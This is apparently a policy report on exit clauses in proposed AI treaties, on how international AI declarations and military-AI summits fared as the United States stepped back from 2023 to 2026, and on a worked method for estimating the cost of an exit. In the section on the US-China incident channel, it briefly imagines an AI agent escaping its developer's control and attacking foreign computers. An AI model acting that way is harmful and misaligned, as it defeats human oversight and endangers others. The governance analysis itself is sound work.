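The model is about secret cheating, but it also helps explain open exits. A state that gives notice loses the advantage of surprise, so its chance of winning depends on its existing lead and on what the others can do before the notice period ends. The length of that period is therefore one of the few things treaty drafters can use to change a leading state's calculation.

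### Two exit clauses for AI treaties

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes leaving very hard. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and remove from its territory the AI chips that the treaty covers.

The drafters would want the chips gone because twelve months' warning is of little use if the leaver can break the treaty's limit on its first day out. The treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training. A data centre with 100,000 of them would pass the limit in about seven hours and could finish a run a hundred times larger in a month. By contrast, the largest group of chips that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, equivalent to 16 H100s, would take about five years to reach the limit.

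Canada or Australia could comply with a clause requiring a departing member to give up its large AI clusters, and the other members could force them to. The United States would have to give up most of the world's large clusters, when its most likely reason for leaving would be to use them. An American government that wanted to race ahead in AI would expel the inspectors and keep the chips. The clause would in effect leave the United States no useful lawful way to exit, and the remaining members would have to fall back on the treaty's penalties, which range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting the forbidden work.

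The drafters may want the agreement to be difficult to leave, since they think uncontrolled development could cause human extinction and an easy exit would defeat the agreement's purpose. But if Helfer is right that exit clauses work as insurance, a leading state would be less willing to sign an agreement that is difficult to leave.

Special hardware might make the clause easier to enforce. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a built-in processor that checks whether each use is allowed, under rules that expire unless representatives of the members renew them. After an exit, the remaining members could stop signing renewals for the departing state's chips. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They also point out that a state that bypassed the restrictions would gain a larger advantage, because its rivals' chips would still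 be restricted.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a cap on training with a much easier exit. NATO members and China would sign, and the cap would last five years, with a possible two-year extension. A member could leave because of "extraordinary events" with four months' notice.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on the risk that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready. Four months is shorter than most notice periods (the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in one study), but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three.

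The reasoning works for a member reacting to an outsider, but not when the danger comes from a leading member that wants to leave. The United States wouldn't need to build anything, because its data centres already exist. The remaining states might need to build, and Finke cites 12 months as the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale data centre. China would also need chips, which American export controls would make harder to get. After four months, the United States could resume training at full scale while the others had barely started to respond.

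Finke suggests having no withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is doubtful support, because it let members leave after about 14 years. A member had to give two years' notice, and its notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in December 1934, further talks in London failed to keep it in, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The other navies had enough time to plan new ships during the notice period, but the countries didn't reach a new agreement that Japan would accept.

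A notice period sometimes gives negotiators enough time to persuade a state to stay. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but after talks with the United States it suspended its withdrawal just before the notice period ended. It left the treaty ten years later.

No single notice period suits both dangers, because a member that fears an outsider needs to be able to leave within about four months, while members that fear a leading state's exit need at least a year's warning. A treaty could, for instance, let any member suspend the cap quickly if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was building, and require 12 months' notice for every other exit. The quick route would depend on evidence the other members could check, so a leading state couldn't use it just because its government had changed its mind.

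## What happened to AI agreements as the United States stepped back, 2023 to 2026

No AI agreement yet restrains frontier developers enough for its exit clause to matter much. But governments have endorsed a series of weaker texts since 2023, some with American support and some without. Comparing them gives only a rough idea of what the other states lost when the United States stepped back, because the texts also differed in subject, host and wording.

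### Summit declarations and the safety report

| Text | Date | Backers | United States | China | What backers agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Identify the risks of frontier AI together |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work out when a model's risks become severe |
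| First International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Make AI inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy |
| Second International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | About 30 countries and organisations | No | Yes | Nothing |
| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Cooperate voluntarily on access, skills, growth and trust |
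| Paris Call | November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | No | No | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share warnings of incidents |

The number of a statement's backers is a poor guide to the effect of American support. The Paris statement had about twice as many backers as the Seoul one, even though the United States refused to sign it. Later hosts invited more countries and chose subjects that almost any government could support. This fits the argument by Downs and his co-authors that states readily agree to things they would do anyway.

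Over the same period, the summits focused less on the most dangerous models. The Bletchley text was mainly about frontier AI. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists seven themes for the New Delhi text. Trustworthy AI is only one of them, alongside others such as energy efficiency, skills and AI for science. Under that theme, the declaration refers to a voluntary platform for sharing technical resources and good practice.

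The summits' shift away from safety began before the American exit, so the exit can't explain all of it. France had already named its meeting the AI Action Summit, dropping "safety" from the title, before Americans voted in November 2024. A more supportive American government might have pushed for stronger language on severe risks in Paris, but France wanted a broader agenda.

The US administration that refused to sign in Paris signed in New Delhi a year later. Neither text required much, so the wording probably made the difference. The New Delhi declaration emphasises economic growth and respect for national sovereignty, which suits a government opposed to global AI governance. A refusal to sign can evidently be temporary, and other governments can persuade the United States to sign again if they ask for little enough, though it is less clear what they gain by doing so.

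The two safety reports make a better comparison, because the project and its leader stayed the same. Most of the first edition's other backers also supported the second, which the United States did not back, though backing a report requires almost nothing of a government.

In late 2026 some governments tried to refocus international AI cooperation on frontier models. In September, Norway, Finland and others called for control of such models, though neither Norway nor Finland hosts a frontier developer. On 9 November, France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

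The Paris Call is more encouraging for optimists than the larger declarations, because American developers joined it even though their own government had stayed out. If this became common, a leading state's exit would remove less of the frontier from cooperation than the coverage figures suggest. But Google and Meta didn't sign, the text has no deadlines, and the words "where appropriate" make it easy to refuse a test. A developer can also drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and no government has promised to make it comply.

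### Three summits on military AI

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each of the three summits produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse. The United States endorsed the 2023 and 2024 texts but not the 2026 text.

| Summit | States attending | Backers at the time | Share | United States | China |
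|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 77 | 57 | 74% | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 96 | 61 | 64% | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 35 | 41% | No | No |

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) lists 57 names for 2023, and Courthouse News reported that 20 other countries attended without signing. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives 61 backers for the second text in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The 2024 attendance figure comes from Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military*, and the 2026 figures come from Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

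More states signed after the 2026 summit. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (RSIS, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore think tank, counted 40 backers three weeks after the summit, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has 45. The late signatures suggest that some governments had been hesitating rather than refusing. But the totals for earlier summits date from the summits themselves, so the fair comparison is with the 35 states that signed at the 2026 summit, 43 per cent fewer than in 2024.

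The drop was too large to be chance, but the United States does not seem to account for all of it. The share of attending states that signed had already fallen by about ten percentage points between 2023 and 2024, when the United States was still a backer. If it had fallen by another ten points, about 45 of the 85 states would have signed on the day. Ten fewer did, including the United States. By this estimate, the American refusal led about nine other states not to sign.

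That estimate is fragile because two summits are too few to show a trend. The refusal lost the text 25 other backers if it would otherwise have kept them all, but possibly none if the share was about to fall sharply anyway.

China provides a second comparison. It backed the 2023 text but declined the 2024 one, while the United States stayed in. The number of backers still rose by four, so one leading state's refusal did not set off a collapse. However, China mattered less to the summits than the United States did. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* calls the United States a key founder of the initiative, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas linked founders' exits in particular to institutional death.

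### Which states dropped out

Of the 57 states that backed the 2023 text, 24 are missing from Spain's 2026 list.

| Region | Backed the 2023 text but not listed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Central and eastern Europe | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Serbia, Slovakia |
| Middle East and North Africa | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Tunisia, Yemen |
| Elsewhere | Azerbaijan, China, El Salvador, Malaysia, Mongolia, Rwanda, United States, Zimbabwe |

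Excluding the United States and China, 22 of 55 states (40 per cent) dropped out. The lists don't show when they did so. Some may have declined in 2024, as China did, and others may simply not have attended in 2026.

The membership changed more than the total number of states suggests. Twelve states on the 2026 list were not on the 2023 list: Albania, Austria, Ghana, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, Panama, the Philippines, Senegal and Ukraine.

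Most of the closest American allies stayed. All six other members of the G7 backed the 2026 text, as did Australia, South Korea and 24 of the 31 other NATO members. If states were following the American example, these allies should have been the most likely to leave, so their support is fairly strong evidence that allies do not automatically copy a leading state.

The Baltic states and Poland fit the idea better. They depend heavily on American protection against Russia and may not have wanted to sign something Washington had rejected. But they had also just left the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, so they may have been wary of any new restraint on their armed forces, regardless of the American position. Finland left the landmine treaty too, yet it still backed the military AI text. Ukraine backed it too, although it was fighting Russia and badly needed American help. Neither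 dependence on the United States nor fear of Russia explains the pattern on its own.

The 45 states also don't include any of the three largest military powers. Russia did not attend the summit, and the United States and China together account for about half of the world's military spending, so losing those two reduced coverage more than losing the other 22.

### Why fewer states signed

The texts became more specific over time, which could have deterred states even if the United States had signed. In the call to action from REAIM (2023), governments mostly acknowledged problems, promised more discussion and invited one another to develop national policies. The 2024 text, reproduced in The Readable's *Full statement* (2024), added principles on testing, human involvement and the control of nuclear weapons.

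The 2026 REAIM text is much more specific about what defence ministries should do. It calls on governments to carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, report incidents and train operators, and encourages them to put a named official in charge of responsible AI. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones.

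This complicates both the optimistic and the pessimistic readings. Without a leader, 45 states accepted a text that was in some respects more demanding than the vague one 61 states accepted, and optimists can call that an improvement. But RSIS notes that the text left out three of the five main recommendations of the summits' own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. A group making up for the loss of American leadership might have been expected to build at least one of the last two.

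According to Just Security, China rejected the 2024 text mainly because of its clause on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The 2026 text had no such clause, but China still didn't endorse it. China may have found a new objection, or seen little point in accepting restraints that the United States had refused. The second explanation would mean that the American refusal influenced China's decision, but there is no direct evidence for it.

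Relations between the United States and Europe were bad in early 2026, partly because of American talk of annexing Greenland. Several delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about those relations had made countries hesitate to sign joint texts. This is the best evidence that the United States affected other states' decisions, but the delegates attributed the hesitation to that uncertainty rather than to the American refusal to sign. Some of the same countries might still have hesitated if the United States had signed but relations had been just as bad.

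RSIS adds that the summit took place later than planned and that governments had lost momentum in the meantime. RSIS thinks it is misleading to blame a parallel discussion at the UN, as some observers did, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions.

Rivalry probably mattered too. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrain themselves more than their adversaries. He said Russia and China were moving fast. A government that reasoned this way would have had doubts about the text whatever position the United States took.

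Together, these causes make it unlikely that the American refusal explains most of the fall, though it probably explains some of it. A reasonable guess is about nine states, but this is not a measured figure.

The United States also changed its own military policy. In January 2026 its defence department published an AI strategy that, according to Just Security, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and allows "any lawful use". The same government declined the text, and it would probably have written much the same strategy had it signed, so the strategy may not be the large direct effect it appears to be. In June the president issued a memorandum on AI in national security with sections on assurance and accountability. Tanner and colleagues report that it also ordered an update of the department's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, so American policy was still changing four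 months after the summit.

### An American initiative that stopped

At the 2023 summit in The Hague, the United States had also announced its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By November 2024 it had 58 backers, which had held a plenary meeting and set up working groups to put its principles into practice. Just Security reports that the process stopped after the change of administration in 2025.

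The Political Declaration is the clearest failure in the record. Its commitments were about as demanding as those in the REAIM texts, and about as many states backed it. The main difference was that it depended on American officials, and none of the 57 other backers took over from them. When the United States lost interest in REAIM, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain still had officials to draft texts and organize meetings.

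Snidal's reasoning about replacing a leader may explain why no other backer took over the working groups. Any of the larger backers probably had the resources to run them, but each could hope that another would. REAIM was also an easier alternative, since they could continue similar discussions there without taking charge of an American project. Just Security expected the REAIM summits to pick up some of the practical work that the American process had left, so they may have made up for part of the loss.

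To estimate the effect of an exit, it therefore helps to know who organises the meetings before counting who attends them. An institution can keep running, though weakened, after a leading state leaves if that state was only a member, but it may stop altogether if the state's own staff ran it. Two cases can't establish this as a rule, but it is consistent with what happened at UNIDO and the Green Climate Fund, where an organisation with its own staff survived an American departure and other governments could still send it money.

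### Britain after the Paris summit

Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, which made it look as if more countries might be pulling back. The British government gave its own reasons, saying the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security. Three days after the summit ended, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

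Britain kept cooperating with other countries after it appeared to follow the United States out in February 2025. It backed the second International AI Safety Report and the 2026 military text, both of which the United States declined to back. Its institute kept testing frontier models, and in April 2026 its technology secretary promised closer work with other middle powers.

Britain's behaviour is evidence against a cascade, but only for a state with unusual reasons to stay. Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit and had the best-known testing institute outside the United States. A country that had invested less might have found it easier to gradually withdraw.

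### The network of testing institutes

The network of AI safety institutes is the body whose loss would matter most for frontier AI, and it has lost no members. It started with ten in November 2024, and the German Marshall Fund still counts ten. The United States chaired the network at first, and Britain became its coordinator in December 2025. This is a modest form of compensation, because another member took over the leading role while the United States stayed in the network.

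Britain's new role may explain the network's new name better than American pressure does. The British institute dropped "safety" from its name in February 2025, the American one in June and the network in December. This order counts against the idea that the others followed the Americans. American influence is still possible, since British ministers had good reason to choose a name that would appeal to the new administration.

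The change of language went further in the United States. The German Marshall Fund reports that in March 2025 the standards agency that houses the American centre told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. The think tank advises Europeans to present joint work as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy. If they do, useful cooperation may continue under other names, and anyone who searches official documents for "AI safety" will overestimate how much has been lost.

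However, the network could have lost much of its value even if its list of members stayed stable. A partial soft exit would reduce how many models the institutes test together and how many unpublished results the American centre passes on, and the list shows neither. The network's survival is therefore evidence against the prediction that it would fall apart, but it is little evidence of whether the network is as useful as it would have been with a more committed American member.

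We also can't tell from this whether the network's other members could manage alone, because the United States hasn't left. American officials can still ask American developers for access and share what they learn. If they stopped, the network would face a much harder test than it has so far.

### The United Nations without American support

UN votes show more clearly how other states behave when the United States is openly opposed. The General Assembly set up its scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

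A few months earlier, the United States had also voted against a resolution on military AI, although it had supported the previous year's version. The resolution passed and scheduled three days of talks in Geneva for June 2026.

These votes are strong evidence that the United States couldn't persuade other governments to abandon the UN's work, but much weaker evidence of what those governments would do if the work required them to restrain their developers or pay for tests. Voting to appoint scientists requires neither, and many governments like having a process in which they have as much say as the United States.

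American opposition no longer looked exceptional when a resolution came closer to something powerful states cared about. The General Assembly passed a resolution that Mexico proposed in 2025 on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, but RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. That includes China, as well as Britain and France, which both backed at least the first and last of the three REAIM texts. An American return would not have removed this obstacle, since the other nuclear powers didn't support the resolution either.

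The Global Dialogue went ahead in July 2026 with American participation at a junior level. It had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that most groups put safety first, while only governments put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and regulation) first. Some participants at a later expert discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and couldn't see where it would lead.

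The UN process has easily survived American opposition, but it was never likely to produce limits on frontier models soon. Even if the United States had been an enthusiastic member, most governments would presumably still have wanted help with development more than such limits. This supports the view that little has been lost so far, at least at the UN.

### New groups led by China and the United States

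China has tried to take advantage of the United States stepping back. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi promoted it at that year's APEC summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. A year after the proposal, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) counted AI partnerships with 28 nations there, mainly from the Global South. These are presumably the signatories other than China.

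Whether the organisation makes up for the United States stepping back depends on what it does. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. At the same conference, China's planning agency released an action plan in which security governance is only one of eight areas. The organisation may make up for some lost American development aid, but that would not replace lost safety work.

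A smaller Chinese project is closer to the testing network's work. At a UN-backed summit in Geneva in July 2026, a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative for organisations around the world to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. China isn't in the testing network, so the initiative could bring in developers that the network finds hard to reach. It could also lead to two sets of tests whose results are hard to compare.

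China might have done all this even if the United States had stayed fully involved. It published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, when American cooperation was near its height. The American retreat probably made the Chinese offer more attractive, but we can't attribute the new organisation entirely to that retreat.

The United States has also formed a group, Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and rare earths. Nine countries and the EU joined at its June 2026 summit, bringing the total to 24 signatories. One of its first projects is a pilot with Panama's ports to speed up shipments from trusted suppliers. Pax Silica doesn't test AI models or set limits on them, so it doesn't replace any of the safety work.

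Joining Pax Silica doesn't seem to have drawn states away from other agreements. Of the nine countries that joined in June, Chile, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Panama are also on Spain's list of backers for the military AI text. Only El Salvador had backed the 2023 text, was absent from the 2026 one and then joined Pax Silica. Governments so far seem willing to sign both kinds of text, probably because neither requires much of them.

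The G7 is a case of cooperation that still includes the United States. At their June 2026 summit, the leaders called for age-appropriate AI systems for children and joint action against AI-generated abuse material. They also discussed supply chains and sharing information about incidents. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which developers report how they manage risks, even though ministers had updated its reporting rules in May. A reluctant member may have kept safety language out, as Kemp feared would happen with climate. The omission could equally reflect the French hosts' priorities, since their Paris summit had also played down severe risks.

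### Direct talks between the United States and China

The most important new arrangement for frontier AI is between only two countries, the United States and China. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Both governments described the agreement in similar terms. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the dialogue would cover both risks and benefits. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

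Some people compared the channel to the Cold War telephone line between Washington and Moscow. Its value will depend on details that the governments left open. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese computers, a warning within an hour could stop China from treating the attack as deliberate, but a warning delayed by a week of legal review would do much less.

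American policy on safety towards China was also inconsistent. Within a week of the summit, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and instead announced a voluntary accord among the leaders of six American technology companies. But on 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue between the two countries had begun.

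After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the understanding is that no major military operation should start without a human taking part. This is one side's description of an understanding with no published text, so it is hard to know what counts as "involved" or "major".

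Nine months earlier, both countries had declined to back a REAIM text under which AI should support human judgement without replacing it. They apparently didn't object to that principle. A state's refusal to sign an international text is therefore weak evidence that it rejects the contents, and counting each refusal as a complete loss of restraint would overstate the loss. But the REAIM text also covered legal reviews, audit trails and incident reports, and there is no sign that the two presidents agreed to any of those.

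These talks cover far more of frontier AI than any of the larger groups do, because the two countries have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest known clusters. That is good evidence for the view that the United States can leave multilateral bodies and still cooperate where it matters most. However, a channel for incidents helps mainly after something has gone wrong, and the two governments have not agreed to limit or jointly test any model.

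The exit also should not be credited with producing the talks, because the United States could probably have had the channel while still backing the summits, the safety report and the testing network. It was backing all three when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, and when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that November that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

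Other governments are not part of the arrangement. If American and Chinese officials learn of a dangerous flaw through the channel, nothing requires them to tell Japan or Kenya, whose citizens may be using the same model. A testing network can spread such a warning more widely than a two-country channel can.

### The call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. The proposal goes well beyond anything governments accepted between 2023 and 2026. Four days earlier, President Trump had restated his opposition to robust regulation.

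Governments have so far outvoted the United States at the UN only on matters that required little of them. Independent oversight would require more, because inspectors might want to see models, data centres or incident records that states and companies prefer to keep private. The Global Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027, falls about halfway through the year Guterres proposed. If a large group of states agreed there to accept outside inspection without waiting for the United States, that would be much better evidence for the optimists than any declaration so far. If they put it off until the United States joined, the pessimists would have a case that doesn't depend on Iran.

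## How to build an estimate, with a worked example

Suppose governments adopt a framework with real inspections, the United States joins, and a later administration pulls out. The other members would have to decide whether to spend more on testing or offer concessions to win the Americans back, so they would need some idea of how much difference the exit made. A rough estimate is good enough if anyone who disagrees can see which number to change.

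### The steps

1. Name the agreement, the state and the event. A threat to leave is much weaker news than a departure. If about 90 per cent of threats come to nothing, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report, the expected loss at the threat stage is only about a tenth of the loss from an actual exit.
2. Choose the outcome. Signatures are easy to count, compliance is harder to check, and risk is what people ultimately care about but nobody can observe directly.
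3. Fix a date. The effect after one year may be very different from the effect after ten.
4. State the counterfactual, including which government would have stayed in and how willingly.
5. Start from a base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in similar past cases.
6. Adjust it for the features of this agreement.
7. Estimate the direct effect, the cuts by other states and the compensation separately, then add them up.
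8. Vary the doubtful inputs, one at a time and then together.

Research on geopolitical forecasting gives some support to starting from a base rate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts over about two decades and found that simple rules, such as assuming recent trends would continue, beat most of them. In a later tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, less than an hour of training made volunteers' forecasts roughly 10 per cent more accurate. The training taught them, among other things, to look for comparable past cases before considering what was special about the new one. Most of the tournament's questions were about events less than a year away, so its results are weaker support for a forecast several years ahead.

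Forecasts of AI agreements can supply some of the inputs. Public forecasting sites such as Metaculus run questions on AI governance, such as whether governments will create an international AI regulator. To estimate the effect of an American exit, forecasters would have to predict the same outcome twice, once assuming that the United States stays and once assuming that it leaves. Even then, the difference between the two forecasts would probably overstate the effect, because an exit is also a sign that relations have worsened for other reasons.

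### Two base rates for almost the same events

The obvious base rate is Heinkelmann-Wild's 2021 finding that 65 per cent of institutions were resilient after an American exit. But the same scholar published a much lower figure after finishing the dissertation. Heinkelmann-Wild (2025), in *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?*, sorted 110 cases into three groups:

| What happened after the American exit | Cases | Share |
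|---|---|---|
| Other states' support stayed stable | 32 | 29% |
| The institution survived but decayed | 62 | 56% |
| The institution failed | 16 | 15% |

UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, is one of the institutions that decayed. After the first Trump administration stopped its contributions, other states followed, and the agency had to cut its services. The Open Skies Treaty, which let members conduct unarmed surveillance flights over one another's territory, is one of those that failed. Russia left after the United States did, and the treaty lost its purpose.

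Both studies cover American exits since 1945, so the difference between 65 and 29 per cent probably comes mostly from how Heinkelmann-Wild defined and coded success. A third summary, Heinkelmann-Wild's *Trump's defiance of international institutions* (2026), is more optimistic still. It found that only a minority of the institutions Trump challenged in his first term seriously declined or collapsed. That is compatible with the 2025 figures if most of the decay was mild.

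The survival rate is more stable. In the 2025 figures, 85 per cent of institutions survived in some form. In von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's separate data, 44 of the 51 organisations (86 per cent) survived after an economically powerful member left. An estimate should therefore treat survival as likely, but continued strength as much less certain.

### The chance that the agreement holds

This example uses a hypothetical agreement whose members test frontier models before release and share the results. Every state with large AI clusters belongs to it, including China. It has a small secretariat and few enforcement powers. The United States leaves at the start of 2027. The task is to estimate what difference this makes by the end of 2029, compared with the same reluctant administration staying in.

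The regression in Heinkelmann-Wild's 2021 draft offers a way to adjust the base rate. Of its four versions, the third has the best balance of fit and simplicity on a standard measure. It gives each institution a score:

*L* = −0.95 + 0.11 × (number of other major powers) − 1.91 (if the leaver is essential) + 1.91 × (institutionalisation) + 1.72 (if linked to human rights)

The chance of resilience is then 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*L*)), where *e* is about 2.718. A score of zero means a 50 per cent chance.

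The imagined agreement includes ten other major powers, and the state that leaves is essential to it. It scores 0.2 for institutionalisation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has no human rights link. This gives *L* = −0.95 + 1.10 − 1.91 + 0.38 = −1.38, so the chance of resilience is about 20 per cent.

The 0-to-1 scale is an assumption, since the draft describes the index only as a count of features. If the index gave one point for each of six features, an equally weak institution would score 1.2 and have a 63 per cent chance of holding. But an institution with all six features would then be virtually certain to hold even without an essential member, so a 0-to-1 scale is much more plausible.

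The result also needs correcting for the lower base rate. In the draft, 75 institutions were resilient and 40 weren't, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. In the 2025 figures, support was stable in 32 cases and not in 78, or odds of about 0.4 to 1. A crude correction is to divide the odds in each case by 4.6, the ratio of the first odds to the second.

| Agreement with ten other major powers | Chance in the draft model | Chance after correction |
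|---|---|---|
| Leaver essential, weak institution | 20% | 5% |
| Leaver not essential, weak institution | 63% | 27% |
| Leaver essential, strong institution | 54% | 20% |
| Leaver essential, weak institution, human rights link | 58% | 24% |

The correction assumes that each feature matters as much under the new coding as under the old, which nobody has tested. The correction still shows that the choice of base rate matters about as much as whether the institution is weak or strong.

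Despite the last row, calling an AI agreement a human rights treaty probably wouldn't help much, because the label wouldn't attract the campaigners who defend human rights institutions.

The coefficients are also uncertain. The penalty for losing an essential member could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 3.3. With that range alone, the draft model's estimate of 20 per cent could be anywhere from 6 to 50 per cent. The draft also gives 1.91 three times, as the coefficient for an essential leaver, the coefficient for institutionalisation, and the test statistic for institutionalisation. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. An error in the institutionalisation coefficient would hardly affect the example, because the agreement's score of 0.2 makes that term small.

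The rest of the calculation uses a 10 per cent chance that the agreement holds, a 60 per cent chance that it weakens and a 30 per cent chance that it fails. The 30 per cent is twice the historical failure rate, because this agreement is weak and has lost an essential member. Applying the model's full penalty to the failure rate would give a little over 50 per cent, which seems too high given that none of the 12 organisations the United States left between 1919 and 2011 died.

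### Why survival is a poor measure of safety

An institution can survive a leading state's exit but end up serving a different purpose. Heinkelmann-Wild gives the example of UNIDO, the UN industrial agency, in an interview with Louis (2025), in *Multilateralism without the United States*. As Western governments left or cut their payments, China paid more and gradually gained enough influence to use the agency to promote its Belt and Road infrastructure programme. New German leadership has since reduced that influence. If we judged only by survival, we would count UNIDO as a success throughout.

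An AI testing agreement could similarly keep its secretariat and annual meeting while its members tested only the models that developers were happy to show them. Or the agreement could collapse while national institutes kept testing much as before, because their own governments wanted the results.

The estimate must therefore include coverage and effort as well as the institution. No study has these numbers, so every input in the next two sections is an assumption.

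### Coverage and effort after an American exit

With the United States outside, the agreement would cover 25 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters. If China left as well, coverage would fall to 10 per cent. If we assume a 50 per cent chance that China leaves when the agreement weakens, and zero coverage if the agreement fails, expected coverage is about 13 per cent, with a range of 5 to 21 per cent depending on China's choice and the chance of failure.

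The agreement might also have run into trouble if the United States had stayed. We assume it would then have had a 60 per cent chance of holding, a 30 per cent chance of weakening and a 10 per cent chance of failing. Expected coverage would have been about 88 per cent, so the exit lowers it by about 75 percentage points.

Effort falls much less, because American testing continues after the international commitment ends. In this example, 100 units represent all the work that members' governments and developers do to test frontier models and fix the faults when the agreement works as intended. We assume the United States supplies 50 units, China 20 and everyone else 30.

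| Assumption | Low loss | Central | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cut in its own effort | 3 units | 10 units | 20 units |
| Chance that the agreement holds, weakens or fails after the exit | 20%, 65%, 15% | 10%, 60%, 30% | 5%, 40%, 55% |
| Cut by the other members if it weakens | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Cut by the other members if it fails | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extra effort by other members | 4 units | 2 units | 0 units |
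| **Net loss from the exit** | **About 0** | **12.5 units** | **About 32 units** |

In the central case, the direct effect is a loss of 10 units. The other members supply 50 units between them, so they cut 5 if the agreement weakens and 15 if it fails. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, their expected cut is 7.5 units. They would have cut 3 units on average even if the United States had stayed, since the agreement might have weakened or failed anyway, so the exit accounts for 4.5. Adding the direct effect and subtracting 2 units of compensation gives a total loss of 12.5 units.

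The central estimate assumes the United States cuts its effort by only a fifth, because the government already tests models under its own voluntary arrangements. If an administration dropped those arrangements too, the result would be closer to the high-loss case.

The extra effort is small because other governments can't easily replace access to American developers. They have sometimes done well where they didn't need the United States. When the United States blocked the World Trade Organization's appeals body, the EU organised a group of trading powers to set up a substitute. According to Louis's interview, China deliberately let the EU lead because the EU was more credible. In Good Authority, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expect China to fill the gaps this time. If it did so in AI, the extra effort might be larger than 2 units, but Western governments might not trust the tests.

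### Which assumptions matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better evidence would help most.

| Input varied from its low to its high value | Net loss |
|---|---|
| American cut in its own effort | 5.5 to 22.5 units |
| How sharply other members react if the agreement weakens or fails | 10 to 16 units |
| Chance that the agreement holds, weakens or fails | 10.5 to 15 units |
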